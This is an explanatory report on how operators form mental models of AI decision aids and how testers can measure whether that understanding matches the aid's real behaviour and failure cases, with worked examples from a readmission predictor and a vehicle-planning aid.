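# Explainability and mental-model mismatch in human-AI teams: how operators' understanding of AI reasoning is tested

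## What it means for an operator to understand an AI decision aid

People who work with an AI decision aid, a system that recommends, classifies or plans while a person makes or can change the final decision, need some idea of how it works and when it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses an invented example to show what can go wrong. A doctor discharging a patient must decide whether to enrol him in a follow-up programme, which is expensive but makes a return to hospital less likely. An AI system predicts whether he will be back within 30 days, and the doctor can follow or override the prediction. The system is right for 95% of patients, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right for 98% of patients, but the doctor does not know that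 it errs on elderly ones.

The better classifier can produce worse decisions. Suppose the old version gets 50 patients in 1,000 wrong, all of them younger, and the doctor has learned to check every younger patient herself and judges them correctly. None of the 50 errors then leads to a wrong decision. The new version makes only 20 errors, but if all 20 concern elderly patients, whom she no longer checks, they all lead to wrong decisions.

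An operator is the person who uses or supervises an AI system during a task and is responsible for the decision. Examples include a doctor who uses an AI decision aid, a judge who uses a reoffending predictor, and a driver who supervises a partly self-driving car. Researchers who work on explainability and human-AI teams study what operators need to know about the system, how to convey that knowledge, and how to test whether operators have it.

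### Mental models

Psychologists would call the doctor's idea of her aid a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to explain and predict what it does. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that their forecasts can guide action. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts his example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that predicts the tides correctly though it looks nothing like the earth, moon and sea. Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory of reasoning on a similar idea. In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) argues that people reason by envisaging the possibilities that fit what they have seen or heard, rather than by following formal rules like those of logic, as an older view held. A doctor who sees a low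 risk score for a frail patient might envisage that the patient is sturdier than he looks, or that the aid lacks some of his records. The second possibility will not occur to her if her model of the aid doesn't allow for missing records.

Donald Norman, who watched people use calculators, text editors and other machines, made the idea practical. Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter from 1983, separates four things:

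- the target system, *t*
- a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which designers, teachers or scientists construct to be accurate and complete
- the user's mental model, *M(t)*
- the scientist's conception of that mental model, *C(M(t))*

Testing an operator's understanding of an AI aid involves four things. The aid itself is *t*. The reference description, *C(t)*, states what is true of the aid, and the tester scores the operator's answers against it. The operator's beliefs about the aid are *M(t)*, which nobody observes directly. The tester has only *C(M(t))*, an account of those beliefs inferred from the operator's answers or behaviour. A low score can therefore mean that the operator is wrong, that the vendor's description of the aid is wrong, or that the question was a bad one.

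Norman found that people's mental models were incomplete and unstable, that people mixed up similar devices, and that they kept habits they themselves called superstitions. His calculator users pressed the clear button several times before each problem, whether the machine needed two presses or none. Norman thought this sensible because one rule worked on every calculator and users didn't have to remember which was which. He wrote that a mental model need not be technically accurate but must be functional. An operator test that rewards textbook knowledge of machine learning would miss that a doctor may have a crude picture of the classifier and still override it when it should be overridden.

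A person may also hold more than one model of a system. According to a National Academies volume on what computer users know, the knowledge people show in routine use can differ substantially from what they show when recovering from an error. Asking operators about routine use of a decision aid may therefore reveal little about how they understand it when something goes wrong.

Researchers do not use the term "mental model" consistently. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, complain that researchers infer mental models from interviews, prediction tests, drawings and card sorting, and that each method rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is. Two studies that both report "better mental models" may therefore have measured different things.

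### Shared mental models

Operators often work in teams, and in 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse extended the idea to teams. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) describes four models that each member may hold, which cover the task and its procedures, the equipment, the teammates and their tendencies, and how the team interacts (who does what, and who tells whom). Later writers often reduce the four to two, knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team. The hypothesis is that members whose models agree can predict what the others need and do, and so coordinate better. Some field evidence supports this. In Lim and Klein's (2006) study of 71 military combat teams, similarity in both kinds of knowledge predicted how well the teams performed.

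Understanding an AI aid involves knowledge of both the equipment and the team. The doctor needs to know that the aid gives no score when a blood test is missing, and that the ward nurse is then supposed to phone the doctor.

A shared mental model is a compatible understanding among team members of the task, the equipment and one another. Much of this literature describes the members' models as similar. *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, for instance, describes members of a high-sharing team as having similar ideas about tasks and about one another. Taken literally, that standard is too strict, since a team by definition combines people with different skills and responsibilities. Andrews and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect any one member to have an accurate model of the whole task in a fairly complex system. The hospital's data engineer knows which records reach the aid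 and the doctor knows which patients have complicated histories, and neither has to learn the other's job. But if the engineer believes that doctors check every score, while the doctors believe that the engineer filters out the unreliable ones, nobody checks. Even a shared model can be false, as when two doctors both wrongly trust the updated aid on elderly patients.

### Situation awareness, display transparency and explanation

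A mental model is long-term knowledge. An operator's knowledge of the present moment is called situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined at three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The doctor perceives that a blood result is missing from the screen, understands that the risk score leaves it out, and expects the score to change when the laboratory reports. She can take the last two steps only because her mental model includes how the aid treats missing results. According to Andrews and colleagues, measuring either the mental model or situation awareness is useful for assessing the other, but not equivalent to measuring it. For example, an operator with an excellent model of the aid may lack situation awareness because she has not looked at the screen.

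A similar distinction applies to the transparency of AI systems. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, divides it into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of her situation awareness. In practice, this means showing her the AI's actions, the reasons for them and its predictions during the task. Explainability gives her the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation, usually after the system has produced it.

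The committee thinks that operators in fast-moving military settings will mostly base their decisions on the display, while explanations will improve the mental model they bring to the next occasion. When there is time to read, as there is before a hospital discharge, both can inform the decision directly. Researchers disagree about the fast cases. Some hold that real-time displays matter more as systems learn and change, because mental models will lag behind. Others reply that operators under load cannot study a display either, so understanding has to come from training and briefings beforehand or from debriefing afterwards. The committee left this as a question for research. The question also matters for test design, since operators who will have the display at work should have it during the test.

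### What an explanation can look like

An explanation can be local, covering one output (why the system flagged this patient), or global, covering the whole system (what it generally relies on and where it is weak). Most forms of explanation that operators see are local, but these may not be what operators want most. *Hello AI* (2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they were shown a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know far more about the assistant than its reasons in a particular case.

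The table gives invented examples of the main forms, for one patient whom the readmission aid rates as high-risk.

| Form | What the doctor might see | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Three admissions this year, +0.25; lives alone, +0.10; normal kidney tests, −0.05 | Whether the same items weigh as much for the next patient |
| Rule | Two or more admissions in six months and no follow-up visit: high risk | How often the rule gives the wrong answer |
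| Similar cases | Five past patients with records like this one, four of whom came back | In what respect the aid treats them as alike |
| Counterfactual | With one admission instead of three, the aid would predict no return | Which other changes would also flip the prediction |
| Written rationale | A paragraph about the patient's history and home situation | Whether these reasons produced the prediction |

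A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Both feature attributions and counterfactuals describe how the aid behaves, but they can be mistaken for medical findings. For example, the fact that living alone raises a patient's score does not show that having company would keep the patient well. Language models now produce written rationales easily, but these can lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. A rationale can be fluent and medically sensible but have little to do with the computation behind the prediction.

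How much an explanation helps also depends on who receives it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, observe that a physician explains a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to a patient. They treat explanation as reconciliation, in which the AI system uses an estimate of the person's mental model of it to choose information that would make that model more accurate. On this view, the same feature attribution could help one doctor and be useless to another who already knew that admissions count but has never heard about the trouble with elderly patients.

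### Mismatch

None of the examples in the table shows the doctor outright when the aid is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) focuses on this question. It describes a mismatch between a person's mental model and the aid's error boundary, which separates the cases the aid gets right from those it gets wrong. The mismatch leads people to accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance).

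"Mismatch" is useful as a broader term for any difference between the operator's mental model and the reference description that can change a decision. This definition excludes harmless errors like the one in the calculator example. Three kinds of mismatch need separate tests.

An operator can be wrong about what the AI is doing now. A doctor might think the score on her screen includes this morning's blood test, when the aid calculated the score last night. In an example from Sanchez and colleagues, a programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list may inadvertently send sensitive data to an outside company.

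An operator can misunderstand why a decision aid gave a patient a particular score. She may think the score was based on the patient's age when the aid used his earlier admissions. This mistake may do no harm for months, until a young patient with many admissions arrives and she dismisses the aid's warning as a glitch.

An operator can also be wrong about when the aid fails, like the doctor after the update. Knowing the reasons does not guarantee that she knows this, and people can learn when an aid fails without being given any reasons. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, many players of a simple game learned from feedback alone which objects an AI adviser misjudged, without ever finding out why.

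Some of an aid's failures, though, are hard to learn by paying attention. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, which his electronic record omits, while the aid may have more recent readings of his physiology than she has. Two patients who look the same to her can differ in the aid's data, so its mistakes seem random to her. More practice will not fix this mismatch unless someone shows her the information she lacks.

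### Where the subject came from, and two meanings of "simulation error"

The subject has roots in aviation and computer science. As cockpits became more automated, human-factors researchers studied pilots who lost track of what the autopilot was doing, and much of the development of situation awareness as a concept came from work on air combat and military command. Computer scientists built expert systems, which reasoned with hand-written rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could explain a conclusion by printing the chain of rules that led to it. According to the National Academies committee, these traces improved both trust and insight but were based on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. Later systems based on deep learning had no readable rules to print. DARPA, the US defence research agency, responded with a programme on explainable AI, and *Explanation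 in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the older literatures for it. The review urged researchers to evaluate the person and the machine as one working system, and described asking people to predict the AI's determinations as a promising way to study their mental models.

These two origins gave "simulation" two meanings. In explainable AI, to simulate a system is to work out its output in one's head, and simulatability is how well someone can do that on new inputs. A wrong answer is a prediction error, as when a doctor expects the aid to flag a patient and it does not. In aviation and the military, a simulation is an exercise with imitation equipment and events. If the operator takes a wrong action during the exercise, this report calls it a simulator error.

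An operator may predict the aid perfectly and still act wrongly in an exercise because she was overloaded or missed an alarm. Andrews and colleagues list workload, stress and fatigue among the factors that make it harder to infer an operator's mental model from her behaviour. She may also complete the exercise without a mistake while understanding nothing about the aid, because she ignored it and did the work herself. Even when she predicts the aid's output correctly, she may not know whether that output is right. A doctor can foresee that the aid will rate an elderly patient as low-risk, for example, and not realise that the rating is wrong.

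## Deciding what the operator must understand

A doctor could learn hundreds of true things about the readmission aid, and most of them would never affect a discharge. Before writing any questions, a tester has to pick out the few that would. These make up the reference description, which the tester can write in four steps:

1. List the decisions the operator makes with the aid, including small ones such as how long to spend checking a recommendation.
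2. For each decision, ask which facts about the aid would change it.
3. Write those facts as statements that somebody could check against logs, test results or design documents.
4. Drop the rest.

Deciding which facts the operator must understand takes the most judgement. One useful test is to imagine an operator who believes the opposite of a fact and look for a case in which she would act differently. A doctor who mistakes the aid's decision trees for a neural network will still discharge the same patients. But if she wrongly thinks the aid reads the social worker's notes, she may trust a low score for a man whose carer has just left him.

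A statement is checkable if two people with access to the records would agree on whether it is true. Statements that rely on adjectives usually fail this test. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*) told operators that an aid with 75% accuracy was "only reasonably reliable". Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*) introduced a very similar aid with 80% accuracy as "a highly reliable system". An operator who memorized either phrase would still not know how often to expect a mistake.

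An operator can score 90% on a long list of facts and miss the one that matters. This is a reason to drop facts that don't change a decision, though testers may be reluctant to drop anything true. Mueller and colleagues, drawing on the study of conversation, add that explaining something people already understand may wrongly suggest to them that they don't. The only facts that stay on the list whether or not they change a decision are those that a law or regulator requires operators to know.

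### A worked example

The aid in the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues is simple enough to describe almost completely. The operator sends one of two uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) to search an area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others can discover it, and each mission weights these scores differently. Conditions on a vehicle's route, such as rain, can raise or lower a score. The aid recommends one vehicle as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B.

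The operator must decide which vehicle to send and how much of her 25 seconds to spend checking the aid's work. Suppose also that the aid receives no intelligence reports, a limit that was not part of the experiment but that a real aid might well have. The table gives a reference description of this aid.

| Statement | What an operator who believed otherwise might do |
|---|---|
| 1. The aid compares the vehicles on travel time, discoverability and fuel, using weights fixed for the mission. | Compare fuel use when travel time carries 80% of the weight |
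| 2. Conditions count only if they lie on a vehicle's route. | Reject a good plan because of a storm elsewhere on the map |
| 3. Plan A is the better choice on about three missions in four. | Accept every plan unchecked, or ignore the aid |
| 4. When Plan A is wrong, the aid has left out a condition on the route or miscalculated its effect. | Spend her time rechecking the weights |
| 5. Some correct plans contain the same kinds of error, but too small to change the choice. | Reject a good plan on finding any slip |
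| 6. Plans marked "highly confident" are right nine times in ten, and those marked "somewhat confident" six times in ten. | Reject every plan marked "somewhat confident" |
| 7. The aid does not receive intelligence reports. | Send a vehicle along a road that a new report calls dangerous |

Statement 6 guards against a mistake pilots have made. In a study of in-flight icing, McGuirl and Sarter found that many pilots disagreed with their aid whenever its confidence was low, even though the aid was sometimes right. In the vehicle task, an operator with that habit would reject 30 correct plans in every 100 missions to avoid 20 wrong ones.

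The description leaves out the formula that converts rain into lost minutes, the programming language, and the vehicles' randomly assigned ID numbers. The tester can turn each remaining statement into a questionnaire item, a question asked while a simulation is frozen, or a mission. For statement 5, she could show the operator a plan with one small slip and see whether he or she keeps the plan.

With only two vehicles, an operator who rightly rejects Plan A is bound to choose correctly. A planner with dozens of possible routes could reject a bad route and pick a worse one, so the description of what she must understand also has to include facts that help her choose a replacement, such as whether the aid's other routes rely on the same faulty map.

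### Checklists for missing facts

A tester who works from a list of decisions can still overlook a whole type of fact. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, offer a scheme that can serve as a check. They adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what a display should tell an operator about an AI agent:

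- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it takes into account.
- Level 3 covers what it projects will happen, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those projections.

One of their examples is a planner that controls several uncrewed vehicles. At level 1 the operator sees each vehicle's fuel, health, role and route. At level 2 she sees why the planner passed over the nearest vehicle, for example because it lacks the equipment for the job. At level 3 she sees how long the mission should take and how likely it is to succeed, and gets a warning if the plan relies on an old weather report.

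Endsley's levels build on one another, since people must understand a situation before they can project how it will develop. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. A reference description for a fast task might therefore contain few facts about the AI's reasoning.

The National Academies committee combined several such schemes into a longer list of what an operator may need to know:

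- what the system is doing now, and in which mode
- its goals, its plans and its progress
- the raw data it is using, and constraints in the environment
- the reasons or factors behind its recommendations
- its capabilities and limits, how well it can handle the present situation, and how it might err
- what it will do next, and with what expected results
- how reliable it has been
- how confident it is in its outputs
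- who is doing which task, and whether the person and the system are each in a fit state to do it

The committee analyzes confidence with a model by Endsley and Jones that separates four sources of uncertainty. The data may be missing, old or contradictory; the algorithm may have misread the data; its forecast may be wrong; and the chosen action may fail even if the forecast is right. An operator benefits from knowing which source applies, because she can ask for a fresher weather report but can do much less about an unpredictable opponent.

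Checking the seven statements for the vehicle aid against this list shows that none covers what happens if the operator runs out of time. The experiment counted a timed-out mission as a wrong answer. In the field, the aid might launch Plan A by itself or send nothing, and the operator would need to know which.

### Whether the extra information improves decisions

The checklists come from theory and expert opinion, so they don't show whether operators decide better when they have the information. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the three levels. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with an agent that recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with level 1 information in one block, levels 1 and 2 in another,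 and all three levels in the third. In each block, the agent's top recommendation was wrong on three missions because of outside information such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

Adding the agent's reasoning raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its advice by 12%. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejection by a further 14% and correct use by 2%, which the researchers did not count as an increase. Trust and perceived usability also rose, while workload and response time did not. The gain in correct rejection is the more valuable result, but it is based on only three wrong recommendations per person at each level.

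Other studies also favour transparency on the whole. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 of them in 2022 and, according to a National Academies committee, found significant support for transparency offsetting the harm done when operators lose track of what the automation is doing. But the committee noted that the types of information vary widely from study to study. The literature therefore generally supports telling operators more, but does not settle which information is worth their time.

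Findings on workload are mixed. Kunze and colleagues found in 2019 that information about uncertainty increased workload, while the committee lists several studies that found no increase from transparency. That list should not include the 2014 report by Chen and colleagues, which contains no experiment of its own. In it, they predict that workload will rise with the amount of information and call for studies to test this.

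Results on trust differ too. Kunze and colleagues found that showing uncertainty increased trust, but an earlier study by Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that it produced no further increase. A rise in trust is a poor measure of success because, according to the 2014 report, an operator who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less.

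More recent experiments suggest that transparency helps people accept good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, 131 students each completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one, which showed how the aid had calculated each score and which conditions it had included. With the fuller display, they accepted correct advice more often (about 91% of the time, up from 86%), decided about a second faster and reported slightly less workload. But they rejected wrong advice only 73% of the time, compared with 72% with the basic display, even though the evidence they needed was on the screen, where a condition that the aid had overlooked was missing from its graph.

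Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments with this task and found the same pattern, along with a stronger bias towards agreeing with the aid. All six came from one research programme, and the two newest used students, so the result may not apply to experienced operators. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that an operator knows a fact just because her display shows it.

Mercado's participants got better at rejecting bad advice and these students did not, possibly because Mercado's agent was wrong more often, on three missions in eight compared with one in four or five for the vehicle aid. Operators may check more carefully when they expect mistakes. In a 2023 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, greater transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable.

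The benefit may also depend on whether the aid gives a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found that extra information improved participants' decisions only when a recommendation came with it. They had expected the information to help most when there was no recommendation, and participants did seem to study it more closely in that case.

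### Before, during or after the task

Once the tester has a list of facts, someone has to decide when operators should receive them. For fast-moving tasks, Endsley favors real-time displays, while Miller (2021) prefers training, briefings and debriefings.

For many facts, the two positions do not conflict. Statements 1 to 5 about the vehicle aid hold on every mission, so an operator can learn them in advance. The confidence label changes between missions, so it has to be on the screen. The dispute is about facts that change after training but take effort to absorb, such as a new weakness in an aid that has just been retrained.

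*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) offers some evidence for briefing operators, but it is uncertain. In the study, 72 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an aid. The rules of the road generally called for a right turn, but the aid sometimes correctly recommended a left. The researchers told participants beforehand that the aid took the rules into account, and participants followed correct left-turn advice 61% of the time. The paper compares this with 48% in an earlier study, but elsewhere gives that study's figure for left-turn advice as 63%, which would mean no improvement. The earlier aid also did not use the rules in its calculations, so any difference could come from the aid rather than the briefing.

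In a second experiment with 56 students, half saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the aid, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it. The result is only weak support for Miller, because the percentages were not very informative. The aid made no errors on the easiest problems and was wrong on 41% of the hardest, but its stated confidence only fell from 80% to 65%. The labels in the 2024 vehicle experiment did match the aid's accuracy, but they brought no net gain, because participants rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice when confidence was lower.

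A warning may be enough for some purposes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, report that people pick up less of an AI system's bias if someone has warned them that it can err. That message is much simpler than most statements in a reference description.

Neither of the 2025 vehicle experiments, with 73 and 88 students, found that letting operators call up information when they wanted it made decisions more accurate than a fixed display did. The students asked for the fuller display on only 41% of missions, although it appeared without delay and added little clutter, and about one in five never asked for it. In the first experiment, those who used both displays tended to choose the fuller one for missions they thought harder.

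To settle the question for a particular task, researchers would have to give operators the same facts at different times, which the ship experiments did not do. One group could get them in a briefing, another on the display, a third in both places and a fourth in neither. Each group would work under both light and heavy workloads. Halfway through the experiment, the aid would change so that it failed on a new kind of case. The display would then show the new weakness, but the briefing would be out of date.

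If Endsley is right about the task, operators with the display should reject more of the new wrong advice than those with only the briefing, even when their workload is heavy. If Miller is right, that advantage should disappear when they are busy, or they should keep it only by neglecting other work. Eye tracking would help show whether operators had looked at the information. The experiment would need many more than three wrong recommendations per person. A fair test of debriefing would also have to run over several sessions, because what operators learn from debriefing after one mission can only help them in later ones.

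## Asking operators to describe the AI, and comparing team members' answers

Once a tester has a reference description, the most direct way to check whether an operator's mental model matches it is to ask her. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2023) offers a guide to doing this, with separate measures for explanation quality, the operator's satisfaction with the explanation, and her mental model of the system.

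Researchers who did not build the system judge the explanation by answering seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is detailed enough and whether it shows how reliable the system is. Operators who have used the system report their satisfaction by rating their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. The two lists are worded almost identically and differ mainly in who answers and whether they have used the system.

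None of the fourteen items covers whether the explanation is true. If a vendor wrote that the readmission aid considers the patient's full record when it actually ignores the social worker's notes, a reviewer could still tick every box, and a doctor could still agree strongly with every statement. Someone would find the error only by asking the doctor which records the aid uses and comparing her answer with the design documents.

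### Why self-rated understanding is weak evidence

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system well enough, but warn that people can feel this way when their understanding is piecemeal or wrong. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand complex mechanisms, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A doctor may be sure she knows how the aid works until someone asks her to explain how it gets from the blood test to the score.

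Asking people to explain a mechanism in full helps correct the illusion that they understand it. A tester who still wants operators to rate their own understanding can therefore collect ratings before and after asking for a full explanation. A large drop suggests that the first rating was unreliable. The second rating is still only an opinion, and such ratings do not track how well people predict an AI's outputs.

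Trust questionnaires have a similar problem. The trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues propose includes the item "I can count on it to be correct all the time," where "it" is the tool. The vehicle aid is wrong on one mission in four, so an operator who strongly agrees with this item gets a higher trust score for a false belief.

Some research on teams also relies on self-ratings. Hanna and Richards (2018) found that better shared mental models between people and virtual agents were associated with more trust, but Andrews and colleagues point out that participants had rated their own shared understanding. Someone who liked the agent might have rated both shared understanding and trust highly.

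### Interviews and thinking aloud

In a structured interview, every operator answers the same questions in the same order. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking operators to name the system's major components or steps, and situations in which it might give wrong answers. The tester then breaks each reply into propositions, which are short statements that relate concepts, and checks whether each proposition appears in the reference description.

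Suppose the description of the vehicle aid contains ten propositions. An operator makes five statements, of which four match the description and one, that the aid reads intelligence reports, is false. She has covered 40% of the description, and 80% of her statements are correct. Hoffman and colleagues propose a percentage of this kind as a sign of completeness, but do not make clear which total to divide by. A tester should report both figures, because an operator who makes a single true statement would be 100% correct while covering only 10% of the description. Neither figure shows how dangerous a false belief is, so the tester also needs the results for each item.

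An operator's score also depends on which reference explanation it is compared with. In the guide's example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, one of them about a magnet on the drive shaft. A driver scored against all of these would lose marks for not knowing about the magnet, which she can safely ignore.

Interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and they reveal little about topics that nobody thinks to raise. The questions can also change the operator's mental model. Andrews and colleagues note that asking an operator how trustworthy an AI is may make her more sceptical. An operator asked "Does the aid receive intelligence reports?" may start to wonder about it for the first time. It is safer to ask open questions before specific ones, and to hold the interview after any simulated mission that counts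 towards the assessment.

Another reason to delay the interview is that people typically form a mental model from what they see while using a system, as Schrills and Franke (2020) observe in *How to Answer Why*. An interview straight after the briefing may mostly test whether the operator remembers the briefing.

To see which beliefs the operator actually uses, the tester can ask her to think aloud while she works. If she says that Plan A must be wrong because of a storm on the far side of the map, she has revealed, without being prompted, a false belief about which conditions count. The tester transcribes her remarks and scores them like interview answers, which takes a long time. Silence is hard to interpret, since an operator who never mentions the aid's confidence label may have ignored it or used it without comment. Talking may also interfere with the task when she has only 25 seconds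 per mission. The tester could instead replay a recording afterwards and ask her to explain each decision, but she may then give reasons she did not have at the time.

Some studies that Hoffman and colleagues describe combine these techniques with prediction. Participants watched a replay of a strategy game between two software agents and, when the game paused, predicted what an agent would do. They later described what it had done and explained their expectations. In one experiment they also described what they took to be the agent's reasoning errors. This task is the most relevant to an operator who must know when to override an aid.

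### Diagrams, cards and ready-made descriptions

Some operators find it easier to draw a system than to talk about it. In a diagramming task, the operator might draw the vehicle aid's inputs as boxes, with arrows leading to its recommendation. A concept map is a stricter version with a label on every arrow, so that "rain on the route", "lengthens" and "travel time" read as a sentence. The tester counts how many of the concepts and links also appear in a map of the reference description. The map can show in detail what the operator knows, including causes and sequences, but it takes time to make and doesn't show whether she can use the knowledge. In a study by St-Cyr and Burns (2002), participants who drew better diagrams did not perform better on a prediction task.

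Card sorting is simpler. The operator gets cards with terms such as "fuel", "storm" and "Plan B", and puts the ones she thinks belong together into piles. The tester then compares her piles with the reference piles by counting the pairs of cards that are together in both or apart in both. Eight cards make 28 possible pairs. The piles show only which ideas she associates. If she puts "storm" with "travel time", she might think that every storm on the map delays the vehicle, or that only storms on its route do.

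A quicker method is to have the operator choose the closest of several written descriptions, which Hoffman and colleagues call the nearest neighbor task. For the vehicle aid, four descriptions might attribute its errors to wrong weights, old maps, badly handled route conditions or random faults. The tester scores whether she picks the right one, and a wrong choice may also show what she believes instead. But an operator who knows nothing has a one-in-four chance of being right, and one whose belief isn't listed has to choose another. People may also recognize a good description that they couldn't have produced themselves. The wrong options work best if they come from mistakes operators made in earlier interviews.

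The tester can also plant errors in a single description and ask the operator to find them. Hoffman and colleagues call this a glitch detector. It can fail because of what researchers call knowledge shields, which are arguments people use to protect an oversimplified idea from contrary evidence. For example, an operator who believes that the aid considers everything may miss the planted error that it "receives all intelligence reports".

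### Freezing the task

All of these methods can miss what an operator knows in the middle of a mission. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), published in 1995, addresses this by stopping a simulation at intervals, blanking the screens, and quizzing the operator about the state of the world. During these pauses, a tester might ask which vehicle the aid recommends, which route conditions it has taken into account, and what it will recommend if the rain clears. The tester can check the first two answers against the simulator's log, and the third by running the aid with the rain removed.

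SAGAT measures situation awareness, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean the operator has a wrong mental model. If she says the aid has included the rain when the log shows it has not, she may have failed to look at the graph, or she may believe the aid never leaves anything out. A general question after the mission, such as whether the aid ever omits a condition, helps to distinguish these explanations. In a similar aviation example from Andrews and colleagues, asking a pilot and copilot what air traffic control will say next tests their knowledge of procedures, but their answers also depend on attention, working memory and equipment reliability.

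Interruptions can be short. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 25 pairs of people in which one person guided the other in drawing a route on a map. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the route, each participant described aloud the team's goal, their partner's intention and their own thinking. This took 10 to 20 seconds. Afterwards, the participants labelled all 2,987 of their actions, using the nearest spoken answer as a reminder. The resulting record is far more detailed than three pauses could produce, but most of it is recollection.

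### When the methods disagree

An operator can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Berry and Broadbent (1988) found that people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method. They suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough. They also suggest that later studies could measure performance alone if mental-model scores correlate with it.

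That shortcut is risky. With 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, so a study this small could easily miss a real relationship or greatly overstate one. The relationship may also hold only for the missions that participants saw, because an operator with a wrong idea of the vehicle aid can do well until a mission depends on an intelligence report.

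Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of the research community than on any theory of mental models. A tester could instead use each method for what it measures best. For the vehicle aid, interviews would reveal unexpected misconceptions, asking operators to choose among descriptions of the aid would show how common those misconceptions are, and freeze probes would show whether operators notice the aid's omissions under time pressure.

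### Similarity and accuracy in a team

When several people use the same aid, the tester can also compare their answers with one another. The simplest measure of similarity is the percentage of questions that two team members answer identically or, for concept maps, the percentage of links they share. In a larger team, the tester can average this percentage over all pairs. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that match the reference description, averaged over the members.

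In the following invented example, two pairs of operators answer four questions about the vehicle aid.

| Question | Reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a storm off the route count? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does the aid receive intelligence reports? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| How often is Plan A the better choice? | 3 in 4 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 3 in 4 | 3 in 4 |
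| What does the aid usually get wrong? | Route conditions | Weights | Weights | Route conditions | Route conditions |

A and B agree on everything and are wrong about everything, so their similarity is 100% and their accuracy is 0%. C and D have a similarity of only 75%, but their average accuracy is 87.5%. Judged on similarity alone, A and B would look like the better team. If a new report warned of danger on a road, both would wrongly assume that the aid had taken it into account, so B would not catch the mistake when checking A's work.

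Two highly accurate operators must give some of the same answers, but similar answers don't show that either operator is accurate. If two operators are right on fractions *a* and *b* of the questions, they must both be right on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them. Two operators who each score 90% therefore agree on at least 80% of the questions. Low similarity scores also need careful interpretation, because two people who guess at random on yes-or-no questions will agree about half the time.

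Similarity is still worth measuring. Some questions, such as which of two operators reports a rejected plan, have no correct answer beyond what the team has agreed. Andrews and colleagues compare this to the convention of passing on the right in a hallway. Similarity can also help locate the source of an error. If everyone gives the same wrong answer, the briefing is a likely cause, while differing wrong answers suggest that individuals have misunderstood or forgotten it.

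Some evidence suggests that each measure predicts how well teams perform. Similarity has predicted performance in simulated air combat and business simulations, as well as in Lim and Klein's combat teams. Accuracy has correlated with performance in military operations and in a simulated search-and-capture task, but at least one study found only a marginal effect.

In teams with specialized roles, a single accuracy score can be misleading. Nancy Cooke, who studies team cognition, proposed several alternatives in 2000. In a hospital, the tester could:

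- test the data engineer on data feeds and the doctor on discharges (heterogeneous accuracy)
- test each of them on the other's job (inter-positional accuracy)
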